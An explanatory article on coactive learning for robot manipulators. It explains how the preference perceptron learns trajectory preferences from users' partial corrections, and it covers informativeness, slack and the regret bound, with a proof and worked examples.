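# Coactive learning: teaching robot arms from trajectories that users improve

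## Why a robot has to learn how people want things carried

In coactive learning, a machine learning system proposes an output, a person provides a somewhat better one, and the system learns what that person values from the difference. Researchers first tried it on web search and film recommendation. They later applied it to robot arms, because people care about how an object is moved as well as where it ends up.

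A robot arm at a grocery checkout carries a kitchen knife across the counter, beside a customer. The arm hits nothing and puts the knife down in the right place, but on the way the blade passes close to the customer. Jain, Sharma and Saxena show this scene in *Beyond Geometric Path Planning* with Baxter, a two-armed robot designed for assembly lines. The person stops the arm, takes hold of its wrist, moves the knife away and rotates it.

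### What a motion planner computes

A robot arm moves by turning its joints. Each joint that can turn independently is a degree of freedom, and the list of all the joint angles at one moment is the arm's configuration. Baxter and the PR2, a research robot for household chores, each have two arms with seven joints per arm, so the configuration of one arm is a list of seven numbers. The gripper's pose takes only six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. Because of the extra joint, an arm can usually take infinitely many postures while holding a cup in one exact spot, much as a person can keep a hand flat on a table and still swing the elbow.

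A trajectory, written y, is the arm's whole path through a task. The robot stores it as a sequence of arm configurations called waypoints. For a seven-joint arm, a trajectory with twenty waypoints is stored as 140 numbers.

A motion planner is a program that finds a trajectory from a start configuration to a goal. An arm with this many joints has far too many configurations to map in advance, so planners commonly work by sampling. The robots in the coactive experiments used one such planner, the rapidly-exploring random tree, which grows a tree of configurations outward from the start. The planner repeatedly picks a random configuration, finds the nearest one already in the tree, and tries a short step from there towards the random one. If a collision checker finds that the arm would hit nothing, the planner adds the step to the tree. It continues until a branch reaches the goal. *Principles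 of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the collision checker as a black box that takes a configuration or a short stretch of path and returns free or not free.

The planner uses no other information about the scene. It accounts for a knife's shape, because the blade takes up room, but not its sharpness, and it treats a full cup the same as an empty one. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) report in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* that, in one of their trials, an untrained robot moving a bowl of water planned a path that took the bowl over a person nearby. Some planners accept a cost, a number for each trajectory that they try to keep low. With the right cost they would go around the person, but somebody has to supply it.

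### Preferences that change with the object and the room

In the published examples, a robot should carry a glass of water upright and smoothly, at a safe distance from electronic devices. It should keep a knife well away from people. It should move heavy items around fragile ones, not over them, even when the direct path is clear, and keep a carton of eggs upright and close to the table.

Any of these is easy to state once somebody has thought of it, but most concern a combination of things, and the rule no longer applies when one of them changes. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) describes a safety filter that restricts how the gripper may rotate while it holds a cup of water, but not while it holds a dry sponge in the same scene. With the cup, the filter cut the gripper's median rotation speed by about 75 percent. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields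 for Manipulation* (2026) gives an example in which furniture matters. A planner that checks only for collisions would accept carrying water directly above a laptop as safe. Putting a shelf between the two makes the same movement less risky, because the shelf would catch a spill.

Jain and colleagues argue that programmers cannot write such preferences into a planner beforehand because they do not know where and how the robot will work. The researchers also hand-coded a planner for comparison. A rule to keep a glass of water upright was easy to specify, but a rule against moving heavy objects over fragile ones was difficult. The hand-coded planner ranked trajectories much worse than the robot that learned.

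The rules could now also come from foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of data, which several recent systems use to infer the hazards in a scene. This weakens the case for having people teach a robot that water damages laptops. Foundation models help less with preferences that differ from person to person. For example, two customers may well disagree about how close to them a robot should carry a knife. Jain and colleagues gave this variation as one of their reasons for learning from the user.

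### Turning a preference into a score

A robot that is to learn preferences needs some form in which to store them. The coactive robots use a score. Let the context, x, stand for everything the robot has to go on before it plans: the task, the object it carries, and the objects and people around it. The model then supposes that the user has a hidden score, or utility, for each trajectory in each context. A feature map, φ, turns a context and a trajectory into a list of numbers, and the utility is a weighted sum of those numbers:

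utility of y in context x = w* · φ(x, y)

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The weights w* express what the user cares about and how much. The robot never observes them, and the user could not state them either.

An invented example with two features shows how this works. The first feature is the share of waypoints at which the arm holds a liquid above an electronic device, and the second is the length of the path in metres. Suppose the user's weights are −10 and −1, so that both features count against a trajectory but the risk of a spill matters far more. The robot can cross the table in a straight line, which is 0.8 metres long and has three of its ten waypoints above a laptop, or it can go around the laptop on a path of 1.2 metres.

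| Object carried | Path | Liquid over electronics | Length (m) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup of water | Over the laptop | 0.3 | 0.8 | −3.8 |
| Cup of water | Round the laptop | 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Dry sponge | Over the laptop | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Dry sponge | Round the laptop | 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |

The detour scores higher when the robot carries the water, and the straight line scores higher when it carries the sponge. The user's weights are the same in both cases, but the different context changes the value of the first feature. One list of weights can therefore cover many objects and rooms, including some the robot has not encountered before.

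A robot with weights of 0 and −1 prefers only short paths, so it would carry the water over the laptop. If it keeps −1 for length, any weight below about −1.33 on the first feature makes it choose the detour, as this user does. It does not have to learn the exact value of −10. Comparisons between trajectories can therefore be enough to learn from, without anyone scoring each trajectory.

However, a weighted sum can reflect only what its features measure. If there is a shelf between the cup and the laptop, the first feature still counts three waypoints as dangerous, and no choice of weights can correct that. Someone has to add a feature that detects the shelf. The real robots used many more than two features, based on the properties of nearby objects, the posture of the arm and the movement of the object it carried.

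### Why full demonstrations are hard to give

The established way to teach a robot such preferences is learning from demonstration. A person performs the task with the robot, which records the motion. A program then learns to reproduce the motion or looks for weights under which the recorded trajectory scores better than the alternatives. This has worked well with skilled teachers, such as the expert pilot who demonstrated manoeuvres for autonomous helicopter flight. The approach usually assumes that the demonstration is the best available motion, or close to it.

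Demonstrating a good trajectory on a seven-joint arm is difficult. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) point out that the teacher has to specify the gripper's location and the arm's full configuration at every time step, and keep them consistent in space and time. It may not even be clear what a good trajectory would look like. The paper gives the example of a robot that has to move a flower vase across a crowded checkout counter. One trajectory leaves the arm contorted, which will make the vase harder to pack, and the other tilts the vase.

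Teachers can steer an arm from a distance, with a joystick or a virtual-reality controller, or guide it by hand. In hand-guiding, which roboticists call kinesthetic teaching, the motors cancel the arm's weight and the person pushes it through the motion. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-guiding with a joystick and with hand gestures. All the users who answered the questionnaire found hand-guiding the easiest. But when the robot replayed the hand-guided demonstrations of the hardest task, wrapping a cable round a fixture, it succeeded only 58 percent of the time, and the other two methods did worse. Most failures across the tasks came from handling errors, such as a poor grasp or a badly aligned probe, and few came from misunderstanding the goal. The study had only eight participants, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that people can know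 quite well what they want an arm to do and still be unable to demonstrate it.

In a harsher test at a German factory, described in *Efficient and Intuitive Teaching of Redundant Robots in Task and Configuration Space*, Emmerich (2015) asked 24 workers, most without practical experience of robots, to guide the gripper of a seven-joint arm along a foam track while keeping the rest of the arm clear of a foam obstacle. Twenty-two hit the obstacle. The gripper strayed from the track by 12 centimetres on average, and two people gave up. Emmerich had made the workspace tight on purpose, so the results are weak evidence about guiding an arm on an open table, but a checkout counter with a customer beside it also leaves the arm less room than an open table.

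In *Assisted Gravity Compensation to Cope with the Complexity of Kinesthetic Teaching*, Emmerich, Nordmann and colleagues similarly concluded from a field study with 48 industrial workers that ordinary hand-guiding of such an arm is too complex for non-experts. The workers did better when a controller managed the arm's posture while they guided the gripper.

The extra joint in a seven-joint arm does not fully explain why the arm is hard to teach by demonstration. In *Investigating the Impact of Robot Degree of Redundancy on Learning from Demonstration*, Bilal, Chacon and colleagues had 24 novices teach such an arm with every joint free and again with one wrist joint locked. With the joint locked, demonstrations took about 26 seconds longer for pressing two buttons and 33 seconds longer for inserting a block, and the participants found both tasks harder. A free joint gives the arm more ways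 to do the task, but also more ways to collide with itself or reach a posture in which it can no longer move in some direction, and the novices had trouble with both. The main difficulty seems to be managing the arm's whole posture at once, which the teacher must still do when a joint is locked.

Demonstrations also take a lot of work. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) collected 100 demonstrations for each task and each method of control, all from one practised person, to train networks on jobs such as opening a drawer. Participants in their user study rated hand-guiding the most intuitive method, but most would have chosen remote control for collecting data on a large scale, because pushing an arm about is tiring. A robot that can already plan its own path and only has to learn which paths people prefer probably needs far fewer examples, but a person still has to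 supply them.

### Improving what the robot proposes

Coactive learning requires less of that person. The robot samples some trajectories and proposes the one that scores highest under its current weights. The person only has to make it somewhat better. In one example from Jain and colleagues, the robot plans to carry a knife through waypoints 1, 2 and 4, which brings the blade close to a flower. The person moves only waypoint 2, to a new position called waypoint 3. The robot then adjusts its weights, treating the corrected trajectory as better than its own but not necessarily the best possible.

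The same authors compare this with using a search engine. Hardly anybody could list the best web pages for a query, but it is easy to click on a result that should rank higher.

The comparison reflects the method's origins. Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced it at Cornell University in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012), using web search, film recommendation and machine translation as examples, and conjectured that it would also suit personal robots. In 2013, Thorsten Joachims and a group of Cornell roboticists under Ashutosh Saxena applied it to the Baxter robot, and the group's work on the PR2 followed.

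## What an improvement tells the learner

### One round

Each correction of a robot's path completes one round of coactive learning. The learner, the program that keeps the weights, receives a context x and proposes its highest-scoring output y. The user returns an improved output ȳ or leaves y alone. The learner then changes its weights to raise the score of ȳ relative to y. The basic algorithm, the preference perceptron, does this by adding the features of ȳ minus those of y to the weights.

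The user never explains the change or scores it, so the learner finds out only that this user prefers ȳ to y in this context, and the next round may bring a different object in a different room. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2011), in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback*, described the same exchange a year before they named it coactive learning. In one of their examples, a service recommends film A to a customer, who browses for a while and rents film B. The service can infer that the customer preferred B to A, but there may be better films that the customer never came across.

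*Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) treats the user as boundedly rational, meaning that people choose sensibly but only among the options they consider. In the model, the user looks for the output with the highest utility within a subset of the possible outputs. For a robot arm, the subset might be the trajectories that a person can reach by moving one waypoint. If the subset includes the robot's proposal and the user compares the options accurately, the user never returns anything worse than the proposal. The robot can search through thousands of trajectories, which the user cannot do, but it must learn what the user values from the user, who can recognize a good trajectory on seeing one.

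### Regret

The learner's aim is to make good proposals, and regret measures how far it falls short. Write U(x, y) for the user's utility, which the model takes to be w* · φ(x, y), and y* for the best available output in context x. The regret of one round is then U(x, y*) − U(x, y). Average regret adds this up over all the rounds and divides by their number, T:

average regret = (1/T) × the sum over all rounds of [U(x, y*) − U(x, y)]

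If three proposals fall short of the best by 0.38, 0.20 and 0.05, the average regret is 0.21. Regret counts only the robot's proposals, so it stays high until they stop needing repair, even if the user repairs every path perfectly.

The learner cannot calculate this number because it never receives any value of U. An observer cannot calculate it either, unless the user is simulated and the researchers chose the user's weights. The guarantee for the preference perceptron is therefore rather surprising, because it limits the regret in a quantity that the learner never observes.

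The comparison with y* is also demanding. When the utility is a weighted sum of the features, a learner with the weights w* would propose y* every time. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) apply the same measure to machine-written text in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. They point out that the best text may be one that no version of the model would produce.

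### Four other kinds of feedback

Learning algorithms differ in what they choose in each round and what feedback they receive. The table compares coactive learning with four established learning settings, using a robot arm as the example.

| Feedback | The learner chooses | The learner receives | With a robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | One output | The best output, y* | The user demonstrates the ideal path |
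| Bandit reward | One output | A number for that output | The user gives the path 6 out of 10 |
| Expert advice | One output | A number for every possible output | The user marks every path the planner sampled |
| Dueling bandits | Two outputs | Which of the two is better | The user watches two paths and picks one |
| Coactive | One output | A better output | The user moves a waypoint |

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, the learner finds out the reward for the choice it made but not for the others. With expert advice, it finds out the reward for every choice. Shivaswamy and Joachims place coactive learning between the two because each round provides information about two outputs, rather than one or all of them. The comparison is loose because coactive feedback includes no rewards. This is an advantage when people give the feedback, since they have difficulty scoring outputs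 consistently.

Coactive learning is most similar to dueling bandits, where the learner also finds out only which of two outputs is better. A dueling bandit learner has to choose both outputs, so it can discover a good trajectory only by trying it. In coactive learning, the user supplies the second output, which can be a trajectory that the learner would not have tried.

Shivaswamy and Joachims measured the difference with simulated users on a web-search dataset. Their dueling algorithm compared its current weights with a randomly altered copy and took a small step towards the copy whenever the copy won. They tried 25 combinations of its two settings and kept the best in hindsight, but the preference perceptron still needed fewer than 100 rounds to match what the dueling algorithm achieved in about 28,000. The ratio would differ with another dueling algorithm or with real people, but searching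 by random steps is clearly slow when the user can indicate a useful direction.

Tucker and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences, uses dueling feedback, in which the model writes two answers and an annotator picks the better one.

A single user action can also serve as more than one kind of feedback. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies people who edit text drafted by a language model. A program can treat the edited text as an example to imitate or as the winner of a comparison with the draft, or it can use the amount of editing as a penalty. If the user only partly improved the draft, imitating the edited text can teach the model to write badly, but the comparison is still valid. A robot could likewise imitate a corrected trajectory, but in coactive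 learning it only ranks that trajectory above its own.

### How much of the gap an improvement closes

A learner whose users made only microscopic improvements could go on making poor proposals for a very long time. To prove anything about regret, Shivaswamy and Joachims therefore needed a measure of how good the feedback is. They call feedback strictly α-informative if in every round

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α × [U(x, y*) − U(x, y)]

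for some α above 0 and at most 1. The left side is what the user gained by changing the proposal, and the bracket on the right is the most that anyone could have gained. Informativeness, α, is thus the share of the gap that the user is sure to close. Suppose a robot proposes a trajectory with utility 0.60, the user returns one with utility 0.88, and the best available has 0.98. The user has gained 0.28 out of a possible 0.38, which is a share of about 0.74. Feedback that is always optimal has an α of 1.

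α is a ratio, so it does not depend on the units of utility. If the three utilities were 60, 88 and 98, α would be the same.

One value of α has to cover all the rounds. A user who closes 74 percent of the gap in one round, 50 percent in the next and 20 percent in the third gives strictly α-informative feedback for any α up to 0.20. α therefore understates how much of the gap most users typically close. In the simulations on web search and film recommendation, regret was lower with α at 1.0 than at 0.1, but by far less than a factor of ten. The simulated searcher went down a list of results until she found five that met the required α, and those five often far exceeded it.

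The learner does not need to know α, which appears only in the analysis. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) uses a looser condition, requiring only that the user, apart from mistakes, can always improve a proposal that is not optimal. With finitely many contexts and outputs, the two conditions are equivalent, because the smallest share of the gap to the optimum that any improvement closes can serve as α. Otherwise the shares might shrink towards zero from round to round, and no single α would work for all of them.

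Real users do make mistakes, and a single change for the worse is enough to break the strict condition. The more forgiving version subtracts a slack, ξ, which can differ from round to round:

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α × [U(x, y*) − U(x, y)] − ξ

Slack is the amount by which a piece of feedback falls short of the assumed informativeness. The bound on average regret includes the average slack divided by α, and this term does not shrink with more rounds. In their 2012 paper, Shivaswamy and Joachims did not allow slack below zero. In 2015 they replaced the inequality with an equation and let slack be negative, so that a round in which the user does better than α can make up for a worse one.

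A third version requires the gain only on average over the user's possible responses. Suppose the proposal is worth 0.60, and the user returns a trajectory worth 0.88 four times out of five but mistakenly returns one worth 0.50 the fifth time. No α satisfies the strict condition, but the expected gain is 0.8 × 0.28 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.204, or about 54 percent of the gap. The feedback is therefore expected α-informative for an α of 0.53 with no slack. The guarantee then covers the expected regret, not the regret of each run. Jain and colleagues proved this form of the guarantee for robot trajectories, and it suits an arm that a person may push a little differently each time.

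Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated a user who returned either an adequate improvement or one of five random outputs, with the probabilities set so that α averaged 0.5. Regret still went to zero, and after many rounds it was close to the regret with a user who always returned an adequate improvement.

Misra and colleagues do not use α. They assume that if text B is k times as probable as text A under the ideal model, a user is k times as likely to turn A into B as to turn B into A. They also assume that the user always has some chance of producing the best text. Such a user usually improves a draft but may occasionally make it worse.

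### Hard cases

The table applies the definition to some awkward users, using invented utilities and α = 0.5. A negative slack means that the user achieved more than half of the possible gain in utility.

| What the user does | Proposed | Returned | Best | Share of gap closed | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a careful correction | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.74 | −0.09 |
| Is tired and changes nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.19 |
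| Overshoots a little | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Overshoots badly | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.98 | −0.21 | 0.27 |
| Spoils a nearly perfect proposal | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | −1 | 0.015 |

If a tired user leaves a poor trajectory unchanged, the preference perceptron does not change its weights, because the proposed trajectory and the user's trajectory have identical features. The weights get no worse, but the robot cannot tell whether the user was tired or satisfied, and it will probably make the same mistake next time.

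Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, model when the expert stops improving a solution. Their expert makes small changes, each of which must raise the solution's utility by at least a fixed amount, κ, to be worth the effort. In one experiment, the solutions were round trips through 20 points. A simulated expert repeatedly removed two links from the route and reconnected it, stopping when no such change would gain at least 0.1. The learner aimed to reduce the number of changes the expert had to make, not the regret. For a robot, this would mean counting how often somebody has to adjust the arm by hand, which can at least be observed. However, the count can fall to zero while the solutions remain poor, if no single small change would improve them.

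Goetschalckx and colleagues describe their assumptions as a strict generalisation of the earlier ones, since neither the program nor the expert has to come near the best solution. Their assumptions are stricter in one respect, however, because a user who makes smaller and smaller corrections as the proposals improve can satisfy the α condition but will eventually gain less than κ.

A user who thinks a knife passes too close to a customer may drag the arm much farther away than necessary, making the path long and awkward. If the new path is still better than the proposal, it counts as an improvement, but it closes less of the gap to the best path than a well-judged correction would. The preference perceptron adds the whole difference in features between the two paths to its weights, so an exaggerated correction can change the weights more than a modest one would, and the user may have to pull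 a later path back in.

When a user fixes one fault and adds another, only the net effect on utility matters. In the earlier example with weights of −10 and −1, carrying the cup of water straight over the laptop had a utility of −3.8. Suppose the user moves the cup clear of the laptop but takes it over a phone for two of the ten waypoints, on a path of 1.0 metres. This raises the utility to −3.0. The best path has a utility of −1.2, so the user has closed 0.8 of the 2.6 gap, or about 31 percent, and the robot has still learned to keep liquid away from electronics.

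As with the shelf above the laptop, this arithmetic misses any fault that no feature measures, such as a tilted cup. *Coactive Critiquing* identifies this as a limit of the method, which assumes that the user and learner share the complete set of features from the start. It proposes asking the user to criticize an output as well as improve it.

When a proposal is nearly optimal, the user needs to make only a tiny improvement but may not notice that one is possible. The share can then be very low, as in the last row, where the user's change lost as much utility as there was to gain. The slack is still very small, because it is measured in utility and both trajectories are good. For the same reason, a user who ignores small faults does limited damage. If the user leaves alone every proposal within 0.05 of the best, the slack in those rounds is at most α × 0.05, which, after division by α, adds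 no more than 0.05 to the bound on average regret.

### Does slack make the condition empty?

With enough slack, any feedback satisfies the condition, even if the user returns random trajectories or deliberately makes the robot's trajectories worse. Shivaswamy and Joachims acknowledge this. One could object that an assumption every user meets cannot support any conclusion about users.

The regret bound becomes weaker as the slack grows. The tired user is the clearest example. If nobody ever corrects the robot, the slack in each round is α times the gap, and dividing by α gives back the gap itself. The average regret is then bounded only by itself plus a positive number, which is true but useless. If careful users and users who overshoot slightly are equally common, their slacks of −0.09 and 0.09 at the same α of 0.5 cancel out, and the bound goes to zero. Lowering α to 0.26 removes almost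 all the slack needed for the slight overshoot, but it weakens the rest of the bound, which is then divided by 0.26 instead of 0.5.

So the slack in the definition only records how far users' feedback falls short of the required improvement. The assumption is that, for some reasonable α, this slack is small on average, which could easily be false. In a web search simulation where users followed relevance ratings that no weighted sum could reproduce, regret levelled off above zero, as the bound allows. It was slightly higher when the simulated users inspected 25 results than when they inspected 10. The ratings contained errors, and a longer search gave the users more chances to pick a result whose rating was too high.

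### What people did in a web search

To test whether ordinary behaviour yields real improvements, Shivaswamy and Joachims reanalysed an earlier experiment at Cornell. In that experiment, described in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), students answered ten questions with Google while a camera tracked their eyes. Five questions required finding a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and five required finding a fact, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. For the relevant part of the experiment, the researchers recruited 22 students and obtained usable eye-tracking data from 16.

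The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three conditions. Some saw Google's results in the normal order, some saw the top two swapped, and some saw the whole page, usually ten results, in reverse order. Software between the browser and Google made the changes. When asked afterwards, none of the students said they had suspected anything.

For each question, Shivaswamy and Joachims took the first list of results as the proposal. They made the improved list by moving everything the student had clicked on while working on the question to the top, including results from later, reworded queries. As a stand-in for utility, they used a standard score that adds up the relevance of the top ten results, as judged by five other people, with less weight for those lower down.

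The improved list scored higher in about 60 percent of cases, lower in about 10 percent, and the same in about 30 percent. In 88 percent of the ties, the list had not changed because the student had clicked only on the top result or on nothing. A learner can recognise these cases and skip them. When the clicks did change the list, they improved it roughly four times out of five. The pattern held in all three conditions. Good results may be harder to find in a bad list, but a bad list is also easier to improve.

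This is good evidence for the weakest form of the assumption, that feedback usually points in the right direction. It does not establish a value for α, because the published percentages count improvements without measuring them against the best possible list. The measure of utility was also imperfect. When two judges each preferred one of two pages, they chose the same one in 86 percent of cases. Corrections to a robot should be clearer in intention, though harder to carry out, because a person who takes hold of a robot's wrist is trying to correct it, while the students were only clicking on links.

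The experiment also provides a reason to treat clicks as comparisons rather than absolute ratings. Students trusted Google's order. In the swapped condition, when the judges rated the second result more relevant than the first, students clicked only the first result in ten cases and only the second in seven. Students who saw the reversed lists clicked on results that were less relevant on average. A click is therefore a poor measure of how good a page is on its own. In an earlier part of the study, Joachims and colleagues inferred instead that a clicked result was better than the results above it that the student had skipped, and these inferences agreed with the judges 81 percent of the time.

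Biases of this kind can still do harm, because errors in the same direction do not average out. *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013) reports that earlier coactive algorithms can become unstable and ineffective when feedback is noisy and biased enough. The paper's new algorithm shows users slightly altered rankings rather than always showing the highest-scoring one. In a study on a live search engine, it did substantially better than the existing algorithms.

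## The preference perceptron and its regret guarantee

The preference perceptron starts with a weight of zero for every feature. In each round it proposes the output y with the highest score, w · φ(x, y), under its current weights w. When the user returns ȳ, it replaces w with

w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

The learner stores only the weights, so it can discard each correction after using it. It also has no step size to set, because multiplying every update by ten would multiply every weight by ten, and the same output would still score highest. Shivaswamy and Joachims published the algorithm in 2011 and kept it unchanged in their later papers.

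### A knife at the checkout

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a knife past a customer. The user cares about how far the knife stays from the customer and how smoothly the arm moves. The user's hidden weights are w* = (0.8, 0.6), so distance matters somewhat more than smoothness. The robot can choose between trajectories A, B and C. At a narrower counter, it can choose only between D and E, which pass the customer at the same distance. The table gives invented feature values for all five trajectories, along with the user's utility and the robot's scores at two stages of learning.

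| Trajectory | Distance | Smoothness | Utility | Score with weights (0.5, −0.2) | Score with weights (0.5, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| C | 1 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.02 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

With zero weights, every trajectory scores 0, and the robot happens to show A, which is smooth but passes right beside the customer. The user moves the arm away and returns B. The features of B minus those of A are (0.5, −0.2), and these numbers become the robot's weights.

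When the same task comes up again, the robot picks C, the best of the three trajectories, even though nobody has shown it C. The user only changed A to B, but C goes further in the same direction, so it scores higher than B under the new weights. A robot that had only memorised the correction would have picked B.

However, the weight on smoothness has the wrong sign. B is less smooth than A, and the user accepted this for the sake of the distance. The algorithm adds the whole difference in features to the weights, so it treats the loss of smoothness as something the user wanted. This does not matter at the first counter, where the differences in distance are large. At the narrow counter, only smoothness distinguishes the two trajectories, so the robot picks the jerky one, E. The user returns D, which adds (0, 0.5) to the weights and makes them (0.5, 0.3). Both signs are now right. The robot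 will choose C at the first counter and D at the narrow one, and it will make no more mistakes if it meets only these two contexts.

The final weights are not a multiple of w*, since the user gives smoothness three quarters as much weight as distance and the robot gives it three fifths as much. This difference has no effect for these five trajectories. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) notes, for a closely related problem, that no data can distinguish two sets of weights that always lead to the same choices. The preference perceptron's guarantee therefore covers the quality of the proposals and does not ensure that the weights approach w*.

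### Why the regret has to fall

For any sequence of contexts, Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that

average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (average slack) / α

Here ‖w*‖ is the length of the list w* (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and R is an upper limit on the length of any feature list φ(x, y). As before, α is the informativeness of the feedback.

The proof looks at the final weights, W, in two ways. It shows that W cannot be very long, and that the user's gains in utility all add up inside it. Write Δ for φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y), the difference that one round adds to the weights. Expanding the square gives the squared length after an update:

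‖w + Δ‖² = ‖w‖² + 2 w · Δ + ‖Δ‖²

In the middle term, w · Δ is the score of ȳ minus the score of y under the current weights. It cannot be positive, because the learner proposed the output with the highest current score. The last term is at most 4R², because two lists of length at most R can differ by at most 2R. Each round therefore adds at most 4R² to the squared length. The weights start at zero, so after T rounds

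‖W‖² ≤ 4R²T, and hence ‖W‖ ≤ 2R√T

The next step uses the assumption that utility is a weighted sum of features. It means that w* · Δ equals U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y), which is what the user gained in that round. Since W is the sum of all the differences,

w* · W = the sum of the user's gains over all rounds

The learner never observes a single one of these gains. But the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the dot product of two lists is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

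sum of the gains ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖W‖ ≤ 2R‖w*‖√T

Finally, the definition of informativeness connects gains to regret. In each round the user gains at least α times the regret, less the slack. Adding this up over all rounds gives

α × (total regret) − (total slack) ≤ 2R‖w*‖√T

Moving the slack to the right and dividing by αT gives the bound.

The proof requires the robot to propose the trajectory with the highest current score. When the user prefers a trajectory that the robot scores lower, the update points partly against the existing weights, which limits the growth of ‖W‖. Without this requirement, every update could point the same way, ‖W‖ could reach 2RT, and the bound on average regret would stay at 2R‖w*‖/α however long the robot practised. A robot that ranks only a sample of trajectories may not meet the requirement, because a person can move the arm to a path that scores higher than anything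 in the sample.

The limit on ‖W‖ does not depend on the quality of the feedback, so even a user who deliberately returned bad trajectories could not make the weights grow faster than the square root of T. Bad feedback affects the regret bound only through the slack.

The theorem also makes no assumption about how contexts arrive, and every round may bring a new one. If a few contexts kept recurring, the learner could simply store the latest improvement for each and propose it next time. With strictly α-informative feedback, each visit would multiply the remaining gap by at most 1 − α, so the total regret in a context would be at most its first gap divided by α. But this learner would have no stored improvement to propose in a new room. The preference perceptron can use what it learned elsewhere because its weights apply to features that different contexts share.

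The ordinary perceptron, an older algorithm for sorting examples into classes, uses a similar update but needs the correct label each time. Its standard guarantee, which Novikoff proved in 1962, limits the number of mistakes. Regret is a better measure for a robot arm because it takes the size of each error into account, whereas a count of mistakes would treat a trajectory slightly worse than the best the same as one that brought a knife up against a customer.

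### The bound and the knife example

Suppose the robot meets the first counter twice and then the narrow counter twice. Its regret is 0.38, 0, 0.30 and 0, which averages 0.17. The user's first correction closed 74 percent of the gap and the other closed all of it, so the feedback is strictly α-informative with α = 0.74 and no slack. The length of w* is 1, and the longest feature list, D's, has length 1.08. With these values the bound is 2.94/√T, or 1.47 after four rounds.

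This is more than eight times the actual average and far above 0.38, the largest regret possible at either counter. The bound does not fall below 0.38 until round 60. By then, if the robot kept meeting the same two counters, its average regret would be about 0.01.

Nearly all of the excess comes from the limit on the length of W. The user's two corrections gained 0.28 and 0.30, or 0.58 in total, and the final weights (0.5, 0.3) have a length of 0.583, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is nearly an equality here. But the proof allows a length of up to 4.33 after four rounds because it assumes that every round adds a difference of length 2R. Here, two rounds added nothing, the two corrections were only about 0.5 long, and the second pointed partly against the first. Replacing the limit with the actual length lowers the bound on average regret to 0.20, close to the true value of 0.17. The learner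 can measure this length, but α and w* remain unknown.

No two utilities can differ by more than 2R‖w*‖, so with no slack the bound is the largest possible regret divided by α√T. It is informative only once T exceeds 1/α², which is 4 rounds when α is 0.5 and 100 rounds when α is 0.1. Halving the bound on average regret takes four times as many rounds, and so does keeping the bound the same when α is halved. The table shows how many rounds the bound requires with the R and w* of the knife example.

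| α | Rounds to guarantee an average regret of 0.10 | Rounds to guarantee 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 468 | 46,800 |
| 0.5 | 1,872 | 187,200 |
| 0.1 | 46,800 | 4,680,000 |

The theorem shows that partial improvements are enough for the average regret to approach zero, and how the worst case depends on their quality. The total regret may still grow without limit, in proportion to √T. The theorem is not a practical estimate of how much teaching a robot needs, because nobody would correct a robot arm thousands of times.

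A higher α lowers the regret bound but does not necessarily lower the actual regret. Suppose the user had returned C, the best trajectory, in the first round. Because this better correction changes more features at once, the weights would have become (1, −0.7), with a larger error on smoothness than before. At the narrow counter, the robot would have shown E, received D, and then shown E again, because the first correction would have raised the smoothness weight only to −0.2 and it would have taken a second to bring it to 0.3. The total regret would have been 0.98 instead of 0.68.

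### Inconsistent users and delayed updates

The proof needs few changes for users who improve a trajectory only on average. The proposal still had the highest score whatever such a user returns, so the limit on the weights holds in every run. The rest of the proof uses expected values and Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected length of W is at most the square root of its expected squared length. The bound is the same, but with expected regret on the left and the average expected slack on the right. Jain and colleagues follow these steps for a robot that keeps two lists of weights, which the proof treats as one long list.

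A busy system may be unable to update after every correction. In the batch version, the learner keeps its weights fixed for k rounds and then adds all k differences at once. Shivaswamy and Joachims state the bound without a proof, describing it as easy to show:

average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖√k / (α√T) + (average slack) / α

Only one step of the earlier argument changes. Every proposal in a batch maximises the score under the same weights, so the middle term still cannot be positive. But the sum of k differences can have length up to 2Rk, so each of the T/k updates can add up to 4R²k² to the squared length of W. That squared length is therefore at most 4R²kT, and its square root gives the extra √k. A robot that updated after every tenth correction could need ten times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

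This worst case requires all the differences in a batch to point the same way. In simulations with k set to 10, 20 and 50, regret fell more slowly than with an update every round. The slowdown was much smaller than √k, probably because the differences within a batch partly cancelled out.

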